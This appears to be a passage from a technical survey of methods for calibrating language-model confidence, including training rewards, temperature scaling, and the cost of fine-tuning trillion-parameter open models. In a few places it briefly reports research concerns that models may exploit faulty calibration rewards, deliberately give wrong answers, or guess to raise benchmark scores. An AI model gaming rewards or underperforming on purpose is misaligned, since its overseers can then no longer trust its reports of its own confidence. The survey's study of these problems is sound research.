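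Another group of methods changes what the stated confidence should match. DCPO, from Ma and colleagues, scores the answer and the confidence separately. Its confidence target blends whether the individual reply is right with the share of all replies to the question that are right. If six of eight replies are right and the two parts count equally, the target is 0.875 for a right reply and 0.375 for a wrong one. Blending makes the training signal less noisy, but DCPO penalises the absolute difference from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Against a plain right-or-wrong label, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right would get an average penalty of 0.42 if the model stated 0.7 confidence, but only 0.30 if it stated 1. Blending weakens this incentive to state extreme confidence but doesn't remove it.

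*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) goes further and uses only the share of right answers to a question as the confidence target. Every reply to that question then has the same target, whether it is right or wrong, so the model learns how hard the question is but not which of its replies are more likely to be wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and uses both in training.

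In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that stated numbers have a weakness that no change to the reward will fix. A model that writes its confidence as text has to sample it, which adds noise. If it states 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always stated 0.8. A model can avoid the noise by always writing the same number in the same situation, but in practice models then use only a few numbers. Fan and colleagues' models used the equivalent of fewer than ten values, even after training with a calibration reward.

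Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, for high and low confidence. After the answer, it reads the two tokens' logits and calculates

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_H − z_L))).

This number can take any value between 0 and 1 and requires no sampling. Training can also adjust the weights directly to reduce the error, instead of trying out numbers and rewarding the better ones. CREDO also gives more weight in training to answers whose outcome differed most from the model's confidence. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and programming than earlier reward-based methods achieved. But a customer with text-only access couldn't calculate the confidence, so the provider would have to return it with the answer.

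### Repairing the effects of other training

Other researchers work on the probabilities the model gives to its answers. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, 2025) attribute much of the overconfidence that follows post-training to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a model that reflected their views would give A 70% of the probability it divides between the two, but preference training tends to push A's share well above that. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong.

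Xiao and colleagues fine-tune the model on questions and answers from a particular field, such as medicine. This greatly lowers its confidence in wrong answers and slightly raises its confidence in right ones. Across the models, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065. They report that the models' other abilities were preserved or improved.

Too much of this training makes the model overconfident again. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a critical accuracy, the highest a perfectly calibrated model can reach. A model below that accuracy is in what they call the calibratable regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. In the non-calibratable regime above it, reducing calibration error also reduces performance.

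For models above the critical accuracy, the method adds a second term to the training loss, which builds histogram binning into training. In each round, it sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each bin, and trains the model's confidence towards that accuracy.

The trade-off at the boundary between the regimes is better understood as a limit on what a particular network learns to express through its own probabilities than as a general limit on accurate models. Histogram binning can correct the confidence of a model of any accuracy without changing any of its answers.

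Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, examined which training examples worsen calibration. They divided questions from OpenBookQA into those that Llama 3 8B could already answer and those it couldn't, then fine-tuned it on six mixtures of equal size. Calibration was worse the more already-known questions the mixture contained. When the model trained on these questions, its accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps while its confidence kept growing, whereas both rose together when it trained on new ones. Guo and colleagues had given a similar explanation for overconfident image classifiers.

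Deleting the known examples does not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, keeps all the examples but adds a term that restrains confidence on the known ones only. It classes an example as known if the model already gives the correct answer a high enough probability, and it updates the cut-off as training proceeds. One option for the added term is label smoothing, which might set the target for the right answer at 0.9 instead of 1, so that training does not reward a higher probability.

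On Llama 3 8B, CogCalib cut ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while maintaining accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, ECE was 56% lower than with temperature scaling. Calibration also improved on datasets not used in training.

CogCalib treats fine-tuning as a cause of overconfidence, while Xiao and colleagues use it to reduce overconfidence. Both can be right if Xiao and colleagues' method works mainly by teaching the model new material. That would also be consistent with their warning against too much training, since new material becomes known after enough repetition.

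*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALM, which is meant to produce a model calibrated across many subjects. A temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. Jin and colleagues suggest that this happens because a single number is too simple, the fixed weights leave too little room for correction, and the fit depends too closely on the labelled examples. CALM therefore gives each token its own temperature and an added shift, and trains the model's weights at the same time.

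It does this by solving two problems, one inside the other:

1. The inner problem is to find the weights that best fit the training answers, given the current temperatures and shifts.
2. The outer problem is to choose the temperatures and shifts that make the resulting model's predictions as spread out as possible on a separate set of questions.

Entropy measures the spread. The outer problem needs no correct answers, so it can't overfit to them. Solving both problems exactly would take far too much computation, so CALM uses a few ordinary training steps to estimate how far the weights are from the best fit.

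Maximising entropy lowers a model's confidence whether or not the model is overconfident. The inner problem limits how far confidence can fall, but nothing in the outer problem makes it stop where confidence matches accuracy. Jin and colleagues chose four models that were badly overconfident after post-training. They report strong calibration on multiple-choice and open questions, and the clearest advantage over other methods, including Xiao and colleagues', on unfamiliar subjects. The approach might worsen calibration on tasks where a model is underconfident, as Claude Sonnet 4 was on the SAT reading questions.

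### How large the trained models were

Nearly all the recent evidence comes from small models:

| Study | What the training used | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Stephanie Lin and colleagues (2022) | Examples of stated confidence | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
| Kadavath and colleagues (2022) | Share of sampled answers that were right | An Anthropic model, 52 billion |
| Kapoor and colleagues (2024) | Graded answers | Llama 2, 13 billion |
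| Wang and colleagues (2025), CogCalib | Restraint on known examples | Llama 2, 13 billion |
| Xiao and colleagues (2025) | Questions from one field | Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8 billion |
| Damani and colleagues (2025) | Reward for correctness and calibration | Qwen3, 8 billion |
| Jin and colleagues (2026), CALM | Spread of predictions | Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8 billion |

The two oldest studies trained the largest models, so size alone doesn't rule out this kind of training. But both teams had help that most researchers lack. Kadavath and colleagues worked for the company that built their model, and Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning. The tasks in both studies were also simpler than those people now give to reasoning models, and GPT-3 was trained only on arithmetic.

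Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. A larger model might judge its own answers better and need fewer examples, but it might also learn to exploit a faulty reward more quickly. Damani and colleagues believe that whether a model learns to give wrong answers on purpose depends partly on its size, so a reward that seems harmless at 7 billion parameters needs testing again at 700 billion.

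## Why might fine-tuning for calibration be infeasible at current model sizes?

Most published calibration training has used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, while the largest open models now have about a trillion. One reason researchers give for not fine-tuning large models is the compute it requires. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) call any calibration method that needs several training runs "prohibitively expensive" for language models, and describe fine-tuning a model to state its confidence as compute-intensive.

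Training a model several times takes far more work than a calibration run. An ensemble, for example, requires training the same model from several random starting points and comparing the answers. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, trained its open model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. Hardly anyone could afford to do that several times. A calibration run might use 100 million tokens, which is 450,000 times fewer.

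Whether fine-tuning for calibration is feasible depends on who wants to do it. A model's developers have both the weights and the hardware. Customers of a closed model can't access the weights, whatever their budget, and people who download a very large open model may lack the hardware to fine-tune it.

### Customers of closed models

A customer can fine-tune a closed model only if the provider sells that service. OpenAI appears not to offer fine-tuning for the GPT-6 models, and Hayes and colleagues cite such restrictions as one reason they built Pinocchio.

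Hosted fine-tuning also limits the choice of method. If customers can only upload examples, they can still train a model to state its confidence, as Stephanie Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3. If a model answers 70% of a company's invoice questions correctly, the company could upload answers to such questions that end with "70%". Rewarding calibrated confidence requires the provider to score each new reply with the customer's formula during training. A probe requires the model's hidden states, and a provider that hides even token probabilities is unlikely to return them.

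For these customers, calibration training is infeasible in the strict sense until the provider offers it, and cheaper hardware won't change that.

### The memory for a trillion parameters

Mistral Large 4 is a useful test case for people who have the weights. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the French company Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral's documentation lists the model as generally available.

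menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* gives its size as about 1,050 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* gave Mistral's figures at the preview as one trillion and 49 billion.

The number of active parameters is so much smaller because the model is a mixture of experts. It contains 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and each step uses four of them plus one that every token shares. Only about 5% of the parameters are used for a given token, so the model needs relatively little computation. But it needs a great deal of memory, because different tokens go to different experts and all of them have to be loaded.

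Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The usual optimiser, Adam, sets the size of each adjustment using running averages of past gradients, which are the directions in which to change the weights. In a common set-up, the machines store the following for each parameter:

| Stored number | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, at 16-bit precision | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| More precise copy of the weight | 4 |
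| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.1 terabytes (TB), and Mistral Large 4 needs 16.8 TB. Accelerators, the chips that train and run these models, often have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so holding 16.8 TB would take 210 of them. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results used to calculate gradients. Their size depends on how many tokens are processed at once. Storing the averages at lower precision, or in ordinary computer memory, would reduce the number of accelerators needed.

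Newer accelerators have more memory. Nvidia's GB300 has about 280 GB, so 60 of them would hold the 16.8 TB. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on systems that link 72 of these chips, and one such system would have over 3 TB left for activations. Few universities own such a system, but a large developer may have hundreds.

LoRA needs much less memory because it freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, it trains two thin matrices with r(m + n) numbers in total, where r is a small number called the rank. If m and n are both 8,192 and r is 16, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 67 million in the full matrix.

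Frozen weights need no gradients or averages, so they take 2 bytes each. For Mistral Large 4, that is 2.1 TB, which requires 27 accelerators with 80 GB each. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each reduces this to about 0.5 TB, or 7 accelerators. If the added matrices had 1% as many parameters as the model, training them at 16 bytes per parameter would take another 168 GB, slightly more than two accelerators can hold.

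Compressing a model to 4 bits slightly changes its probabilities, so training the 4-bit version may not calibrate the 16-bit version. Anyone who attaches the added matrices to the 16-bit weights should measure calibration again.

### The computing is the smaller cost

A standard estimate of the arithmetic in training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four more, two to pass the error back through the layers and two to calculate the gradients of the weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so it skips most of the weight-gradient operations and saves about a third of the total computation.

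Full fine-tuning of a model with 52 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. An accelerator that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 22 hours, or 20 hours using the preview's figure of 49 billion active parameters. One hundred million tokens is enough for 20,000 graded answers of 5,000 tokens each, about as many answers as Kapoor and colleagues used.

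The same arithmetic applies to other open models. Thinking Machines Lab's launch post, *Inkling* (2026), gives Inkling's size as 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The company's newer Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion, 17 billion of them active, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report of 6 November that expected the weights to be released a week later. The table compares them with a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. The three middle columns give the number of 80 GB accelerators needed, excluding memory for activations and LoRA's added matrices.

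| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit | LoRA, 4-bit | Accelerator-hours for full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion | 14 | 2 | 1 | 29 |
| Inkling 2 Small, 594 billion | 119 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Inkling, 975 billion | 195 | 25 | 7 | 17 |
| Mistral Large 4, 1,050 billion | 210 | 27 | 7 | 22 |

Mistral Large 4 needs fifteen times as much memory as the dense model but less computation. Total parameter count is therefore a poor predictor of how long fine-tuning takes.

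The Mistral run would in theory take about six minutes on 210 accelerators, but they would spend much of their time exchanging data, especially because tokens have to travel to experts on other machines. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the run would take about an hour. At an illustrative rate of $3 an hour each, 210 accelerators cost about $15,000 a day. Thirty, enough for LoRA at 16 bits with a little room to spare, cost about $2,200 a day. Nearly all of that money pays for holding the model in memory while engineers get the run to work.

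Training by reward takes more accelerator time because the model has to generate new replies throughout. If it writes 16 replies of 2,500 tokens to each of 20,000 questions, training on those 800 million tokens takes about 170 accelerator-hours. Generating them takes only a third as many operations, but accelerators are inefficient at this because they have to produce each reply one token at a time. If they perform operations at a tenth of the rate they reach in training, generation takes about 580 hours. The total is then 750 hours, 35 times as much as the supervised run.

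At $3 an hour, generating the replies would cost about $1,700. As a rough check, Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for its hosted model, so 800 million would cost $1,680. The trainer couldn't buy the replies from Mistral, though, because they have to come from the model as it changes during training.

These estimates leave out failed runs, salaries and testing, so they could easily be several times too low. But many companies could afford even ten times the total. Memory and engineering therefore limit supervised calibration training of a trillion-parameter model more than the amount of computation does.

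### Renting the machines and the engineers

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), fine-tuning used to require an infrastructure team, a supply of accelerators, software libraries, and time to debug errors and failed runs. The company sells Tinker, a service that takes over this work, so it has an incentive to make the alternative sound difficult. Still, its list is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which a short run requires long preparation.

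Tinker's customers supply the data and write the training procedure, including the reward or loss, and the service runs it on the company's machines. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Tinker chooses the hardware, recovers from errors automatically, and uses LoRA to keep costs down. Because customers choose the reward, they could use the one that Damani and colleagues designed for correctness and calibration, which they couldn't do with a service that accepts only examples.

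In December 2025, Thinking Machines Lab announced that it had opened Tinker, its fine-tuning service, to everyone and added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Inkling followed in July 2026 and Inkling 2 Small in November. A small company without its own accelerators can therefore fine-tune a model of roughly a trillion parameters, which is strong evidence against a general claim that fine-tuning at this size is infeasible.

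Tinker charges per million tokens, with separate rates for reading input, generating text and training. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, a post for the cloud-computing company Beam, puts the training price for the small model Qwen3-8B at $0.44 from 17 July 2026, up from $0.40. At that rate, training on 100 million tokens costs $44. The formula above gives about $10 for the same computation on rented accelerators, a slightly larger gap than Huynh's estimate that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw computing for small models. Huynh considers Tinker cheap for short experiments and for large mixture-of-experts models, where customers would otherwise have to rent many accelerators at once.

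If the training price rose in proportion to active parameters, the same run on Inkling would cost about $230. The real price is probably higher because Inkling needs much more memory, but it would have to be many times higher to make one supervised run unaffordable.

Tests designed around paying customers' needs suggest that training on Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service can work at this scale. In one test, the lab used reinforcement learning to train Inkling 2 Small on an investment-analysis task built from recordings of company earnings calls. 智东西 reports that the model needed 75 training steps to match the performance its predecessor reached in 200. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a project closer to calibration, in which the forecasting company Mantic used Tinker to train models to predict geopolitical and other events.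 Forecasters are usually judged on the probabilities they state, so training models to forecast requires many of the same methods as training them for calibration.

Models may also take over some of the engineering. In another demonstration by the company, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on its own. It wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training set-ups and corrected errors, which took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. The company says the fine-tuned model's prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%. But a 4-billion-parameter model fits on one accelerator, so the task avoided the hardest part of training a large model.

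Running the trained model can cost more than training it. A company that keeps its own 16-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 needs at least 27 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. At $3 an hour each, they cost over $1,900 a day, enough to buy more than 900 million output tokens from Mistral's hosted version. A private copy makes financial sense only for heavy users, or for those who need one anyway to protect confidential data. LoRA also lowers this cost, because a host can keep one copy of the frozen weights and attach each customer's small matrices when needed.

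The licence for Mistral Large 4 allows further training and commercial use, but companies that offer the model to others as a service need a separate agreement with Mistral. A hospital could train a better-calibrated version for its own doctors, but a start-up would have to negotiate with Mistral before selling access to one.

### Finding answers that are wrong

Calibration training needs wrong answers as well as right ones, and strong models make few mistakes on most existing tests. Hayes and colleagues call this the central challenge in training a calibrator. They trained a separate model, but training the answering model on graded answers presents the same problem.

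If a model is right 95% of the time, 20,000 graded answers include only 1,000 mistakes, and collecting 5,000 mistakes would take 100,000 answers. The difficulty is finding 100,000 suitable questions with reliable reference answers. Generating the model's answers would cost only about $1,050 at Mistral's price, at 5,000 tokens each.

Errors in grading also matter more as models improve. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 3% of the right answers, perhaps because of unusual wording. It would mark 570 of the 19,000 right answers in the first example as wrong. Even if it caught every real mistake, 36% of the answers it marked wrong would be right. The model might learn to be less confident whenever it words an answer unusually.

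The obvious remedy is to use harder questions, and strong models still often fail on questions with images. Learning from these mistakes helped Hayes and colleagues' calibrator judge text answers, most of all when difficult text questions were scarce. The same approach might work for fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that it does, and it wouldn't work for a model that reads only text.

Calibration may be easier for a company with a narrow task. If the model gets 70% of its questions right, a few thousand past cases with known outcomes contain enough errors to make calibration on that task feasible, although it may not carry over to others. Calibrating a model on every subject is harder, but developers can pay experts to write questions and grade answers.

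### Starting again with each release

A set of LoRA matrices works only with the weights it was trained on. When a developer releases a new model, the user has to train a new set or keep using the old model.

Mistral (2025) released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, on 2 December 2025. The company deprecated it on 31 October 2026, two days after releasing the weights of Large 4. Someone who calibrated Large 3 on its first day would have had less than eleven months before Mistral directed users to Large 4. The next update may come sooner, because Mistral said at the October preview that the reinforcement learning behind Large 4 was still running and that it expected rapid improvements within weeks and months.

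Unlike customers of a closed service, users of open weights can keep running an old model after its developer retires it, but they give up the new model's accuracy. For many tasks, a few more right answers would be more useful than better estimates of which answers are wrong.

The user can reuse the questions, reference answers and training code, but has to collect and grade the new model's answers to every question. Some questions will be too easy for the new model. The user also has to test calibration again, which can take thousands of labels if small differences matter. An external calibrator such as Pinocchio requires less upkeep, because the user can adapt it to a new model with far fewer labels.

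### Interference with other training

Organisations usually fine-tune a large model to improve it on their own documents or tasks, and this training can undo good calibration. In the tests by Wang and colleagues that led to CogCalib, calibration was worse when the model could already answer just a fifth of the training questions than when it could answer none of them.

Training on familiar questions also made the model's confidence less informative. When tested on questions unlike those in training, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 after 600 steps on familiar questions, compared with 0.85 after 600 steps on new ones. After training on familiar questions, its average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers.

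This problem is probably worse for larger models, because more of any training set is already familiar to them. Using only unfamiliar material is also risky. Wang and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new facts could cause it to make up others.

CogCalib avoids this choice by treating familiar examples differently, but it has to identify them correctly. Its check agreed with a slower test based on repeated answers about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but only about 84% of the time on open questions. CogCalib would therefore treat roughly one open question in six wrongly. This error could matter for very large models, since many of their uses involve open questions.

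Preference training tends to make models overconfident, so calibrating before it might have little lasting effect. Calibrating last avoids this, but risks changing the behaviour the developer has just trained. The Indian Express points out that organisations that fine-tune Inkling could become responsible for the safety of their own version. They would have to test more than calibration before using it.

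Kapoor and colleagues' approach largely avoids interference because the trained version only grades the original model's answers. However, each answer then needs a second pass. The approach is a good one to try first for people who want calibrated confidence from a very large open model without changing how it answers.

### Little evidence at this size

Some calibration methods would be impossible at current model sizes if computed exactly. An exact version of CALM, for example, would use the Hessian, a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up about 128 million TB.

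Jin and colleagues are clearly right that this is computationally infeasible, but CALM only approximates it. If the approximation made CALM need ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, a run with 100 million tokens on Mistral Large 4 would still take only about 220 accelerator-hours. They say the approximation makes this kind of training practical at scale, although they tested it only on small models.

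The cost of a run is therefore easier to predict than its benefit. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of label smoothing, one of the options in CogCalib, may depend on a model's size and vocabulary. The best learning rate, rank and weight for a calibration penalty may also differ between models, and finding them takes trial runs. By the estimates above, ten supervised runs would take about 220 accelerator-hours, and ten reward-based runs about 7,500. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the supervised runs would cost about $650 and the reward-based runs about $22,500, excluding the cost of holding the model in memory between runs.

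A university group might manage the first but hesitate over the second, especially if the result could be a paper showing that the method doesn't work on large models. This may explain why so few researchers have tried. The lack of published results is a good reason to expect surprises, but it isn't evidence that the training would fail.

### What developers have to gain

Developers of large models already train them with reinforcement learning, so adding calibration would add little to the cost of training. If a model writes 2,500 tokens in reply to a training question, stating its confidence in five more tokens lengthens the reply by 0.2%. Developers already have to grade each reply to reward correctness, and they can use the same grade to reward calibration.

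At least one developer appears to have trained a model of nearly a trillion parameters for calibration. The Indian Express describes the model, Inkling, as trained to give calibrated responses. A customer would still need test results to know how well the training worked, but the report does show that a developer with about 200 employees considered calibration worth pursuing in a model of this size.

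Other developers may train for calibration without saying so. The stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 was fairly informative on ConfidenceBench, but outsiders can't tell whether this resulted from deliberate training or was a by-product of better reasoning.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer an explanation for weak incentives. They argue that most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

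For example, suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses and gets 8 of them right. The second model scores higher, 68 to 60, although it gave 32 wrong answers and the first gave none. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer, the second model would score −28. Kalai and colleagues want developers to score the main tests in a similar way, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence while the main ones still favoured guessing.

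Accuracy-only tests explain why models answer when they should decline better than they explain poor stated confidence. A model can guess, state 20% confidence and still get the point if it is right. Because these tests neither penalize nor reward accurate statements of confidence, developers who improve calibration see little benefit in their scores. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of accuracy from calibration training can be small, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model.

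Customers could change these incentives by asking for calibration figures before they buy. Developers have the weights, machines and graded answers needed to train for calibration, so if they don't do it, it's because they prioritize other things.

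## What can be done for a very large open model without retraining it?

Someone with enough hardware to run a trillion-parameter open model, but not to train it, can still read its logits and hidden states. If they have labelled answers for the task, they can fit an ordinary temperature with very little computation. But a temperature that suits one task often doesn't suit another, and people tend to use a model this large for many tasks.

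### Why a temperature doesn't transfer

A fitted temperature brings a model's average confidence close to its accuracy on the questions used for fitting. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit of its top answer is always 3 higher than the other's, which gives the top answer a probability of 0.95. If the model gets 80% of trivia questions right and 60% of legal ones, the best temperature is 2.2 for trivia and 7.4 for law. With the trivia temperature, its legal answers would have 80% confidence, 20 percentage points above their accuracy.

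*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions. Applying a temperature fitted on one set to another raised expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.089.

A temperature fitted on other tasks can still be much better than none. Shen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on the 57 subjects of MMLU. ECE averaged 0.260 without correction, 0.119 with a temperature fitted on the other 56 subjects, and 0.062 with one fitted on the subject's own labels. A method that needs no labels for the new task is therefore worth using only if it lowers ECE from 0.119 towards 0.062.

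### Thermometer

Shen and colleagues' own method, Thermometer, uses a small auxiliary network to predict the temperature for a new task from its questions alone. It works as follows:

1. Run the unchanged language model on labelled questions from many tasks, and store the last hidden state and the logits for each question.
2. Feed each hidden state into the small network, which turns it into one positive number. The average over a batch of questions from the same task is that task's temperature.
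3. Divide the logits by this temperature, and adjust the small network so that the correct answers become more likely. A mild penalty discourages temperatures that are very large or close to zero.
4. For a new task, average the network's outputs over some of its questions. This step needs no answers.

For Llama 2 7B, the network has about 6 million parameters, less than 0.1% as many as the language model. It makes answering about 0.5% slower. The table shows average ECE, with "shared temperature" meaning one fitted on other tasks:

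| Model and test | Uncorrected | Shared temperature | Thermometer | Task's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Llama 2 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| Llama 2 7B, MRQA | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| Flan-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| Flan-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

With Llama 2 7B, Thermometer improved calibration in every MMLU subject. But with the same model, it did no better than a shared temperature on BIG-bench, a varied collection from which Shen and colleagues took 23 tasks. On MRQA, which contains questions about short passages, the difference was within the margin of error.

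The MRQA results also use a very loose definition of a correct answer. The model wrote a short answer and then judged whether it was correct, and Thermometer calibrated the probability of "yes". An answer counted as correct if it shared even one word with the reference, so "University of Oxford" would pass when the reference was "University of Cambridge".

On MMLU, Thermometer beat ordinary temperature scaling only when temperature scaling had fewer than about thirty labelled answers. Anyone who can label a few dozen answers for a task probably doesn't need Thermometer. It makes more sense for a service that constantly receives new kinds of question and can't label answers for each.

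The most useful result for very large models is that temperatures predicted from Llama 2 7B also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The small model provides the hidden states, so the larger one only has to provide the log-probabilities of the answer options. However, this requires a small model from the same family, and the temperatures may not transfer to a trillion-parameter model, which is over 100 times the size of Llama 2 7B. The larger model might also need a different temperature because it is more accurate.

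### A temperature for each token

In the sentence "The war ended in 1648", only the date is at much risk of being wrong. A single temperature fitted to whole replies mostly reflects the ordinary words around such facts. Xie, Chen and colleagues therefore predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's last hidden state (*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, 2024).

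The temperature predictor is trained on a general set of instructions with good replies. When the model's top token matches the reply's token, training makes that token more likely. When it doesn't match, the target is an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary, which pushes the temperature up. A mismatch may only mean that the model would have used different words, so the predictor may learn where wording is hard to guess as well as where facts are doubtful.

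On MMLU, Llama 2 13B had an ECE of 0.228 without correction, 0.175 with a single temperature fitted on the same instructions, and 0.092 with adaptive temperatures. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.484, 0.443 and 0.192. None of the methods used labels from these tests.

On TriviaQA, a single temperature and adaptive temperatures gave Llama 2 13B almost the same ECE (0.065 and 0.061), but the adaptive version had a worse Brier score (0.200, compared with 0.185). Because the calibration errors were so similar, this suggests that the adaptive version was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure.

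Shen and colleagues found that one temperature per task worked slightly better than one per question. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for adaptive temperatures, because the single temperature that Xie and colleagues used for comparison came from general instructions and wasn't suited to any particular test. Neither result shows that adaptive temperatures would beat a single temperature fitted on the task's own labels.

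The best predictor was a full extra layer of the kind Llama 2 uses. In a trillion-parameter model, one such layer could have billions of parameters. A linear function did nearly as well on Llama 2 7B, with an ECE of 0.140 on MMLU, compared with 0.125 for the full layer and 0.298 without correction. It would therefore be sensible to try the linear function first.

### Matching the base model's confidence

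Base models are often better calibrated than the post-trained models made from them, and some developers publish both. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model's probabilities in place of labels. Its method, DACA, gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and chooses a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities close to the base model's.

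Copying the base model's confidence on every question would make the post-trained model underconfident. If a calibrated base model is right 60% of the time and the post-trained model 70%, the copied confidence would be 10 percentage points too low on average.

Questions on which the models choose different answers make this worse. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives a probability of 0.3 to the one that the post-trained model ranks first. No temperature can bring the post-trained model's probability for that option below 0.5, so an infinite temperature gives the closest match. Luo and colleagues state the same result for any number of options when the base model gives the chosen option less than an equal share. With more than two options, this can fail if the base model's top choice is a close second in the post-trained model, but such disagreements still tend to push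 the temperature up.

DACA therefore drops every question on which the models disagree. On the rest, both models give the same answer, so they are both right or both wrong, and the base model's confidence at least refers to that answer.

| Model, tested on MedMCQA | Uncorrected ECE | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
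| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.205 | 0.067 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.212 | 0.070 | – |

MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance exams. On the first two models, DACA matched temperature scaling without labels. For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, DACA used Gemma 3 12B, a small base model from another developer, as the reference. DeepSeek-V3 is an open model with 671 billion parameters, so its result is one of the few for calibrating a model close in size to today's largest open models. Luo and colleagues queried it through an API, so they didn't have to host it.

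An answer is more likely to be right if a much stronger model agrees with it, but DACA doesn't account for this. Suppose a small base model is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.7 on every question, and a large model is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, 98% of the answers they agreed on would be right, but DACA's target confidence would still be 0.7. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it might explain part of the error that remained on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

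Results on open questions were much weaker. Luo and colleagues had models judge their own answers to TruthfulQA and calibrated the probability of "yes". On Qwen2.5 32B, ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.052, but the Brier score was 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.250 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. None of the six models did better than 0.250 after correction.

Luo and colleagues also report that answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate after correction. Most of this gain probably comes from fewer answers passing the threshold, because a single temperature barely changes how the answers rank by confidence. A user could get much the same effect by setting a higher threshold on the original scores.

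### Having the base model score the answer

BaseCal avoids the problem of disagreement by having the base model score the answer that the post-trained model actually wrote. In the first version, BaseCal-ReEval, the base model reads the question and the answer, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens:

confidence = (1/T) Σₜ P_base(token t | question, earlier tokens), for an answer of T tokens.

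If the base model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the confidence is their average, 0.8. In a longer answer, the average can stay high even when one word is doubtful. For example, nine tokens at 0.99 and a wrong name at 0.2 average 0.91.

ReEval requires running a second model of the same size for every answer. For Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits, that would mean another 27 accelerators, assuming that its base weights were available. The second version, BaseCal-Proj, needs the whole base model only during preparation:

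1. Have the post-trained model answer up to 10,000 questions.
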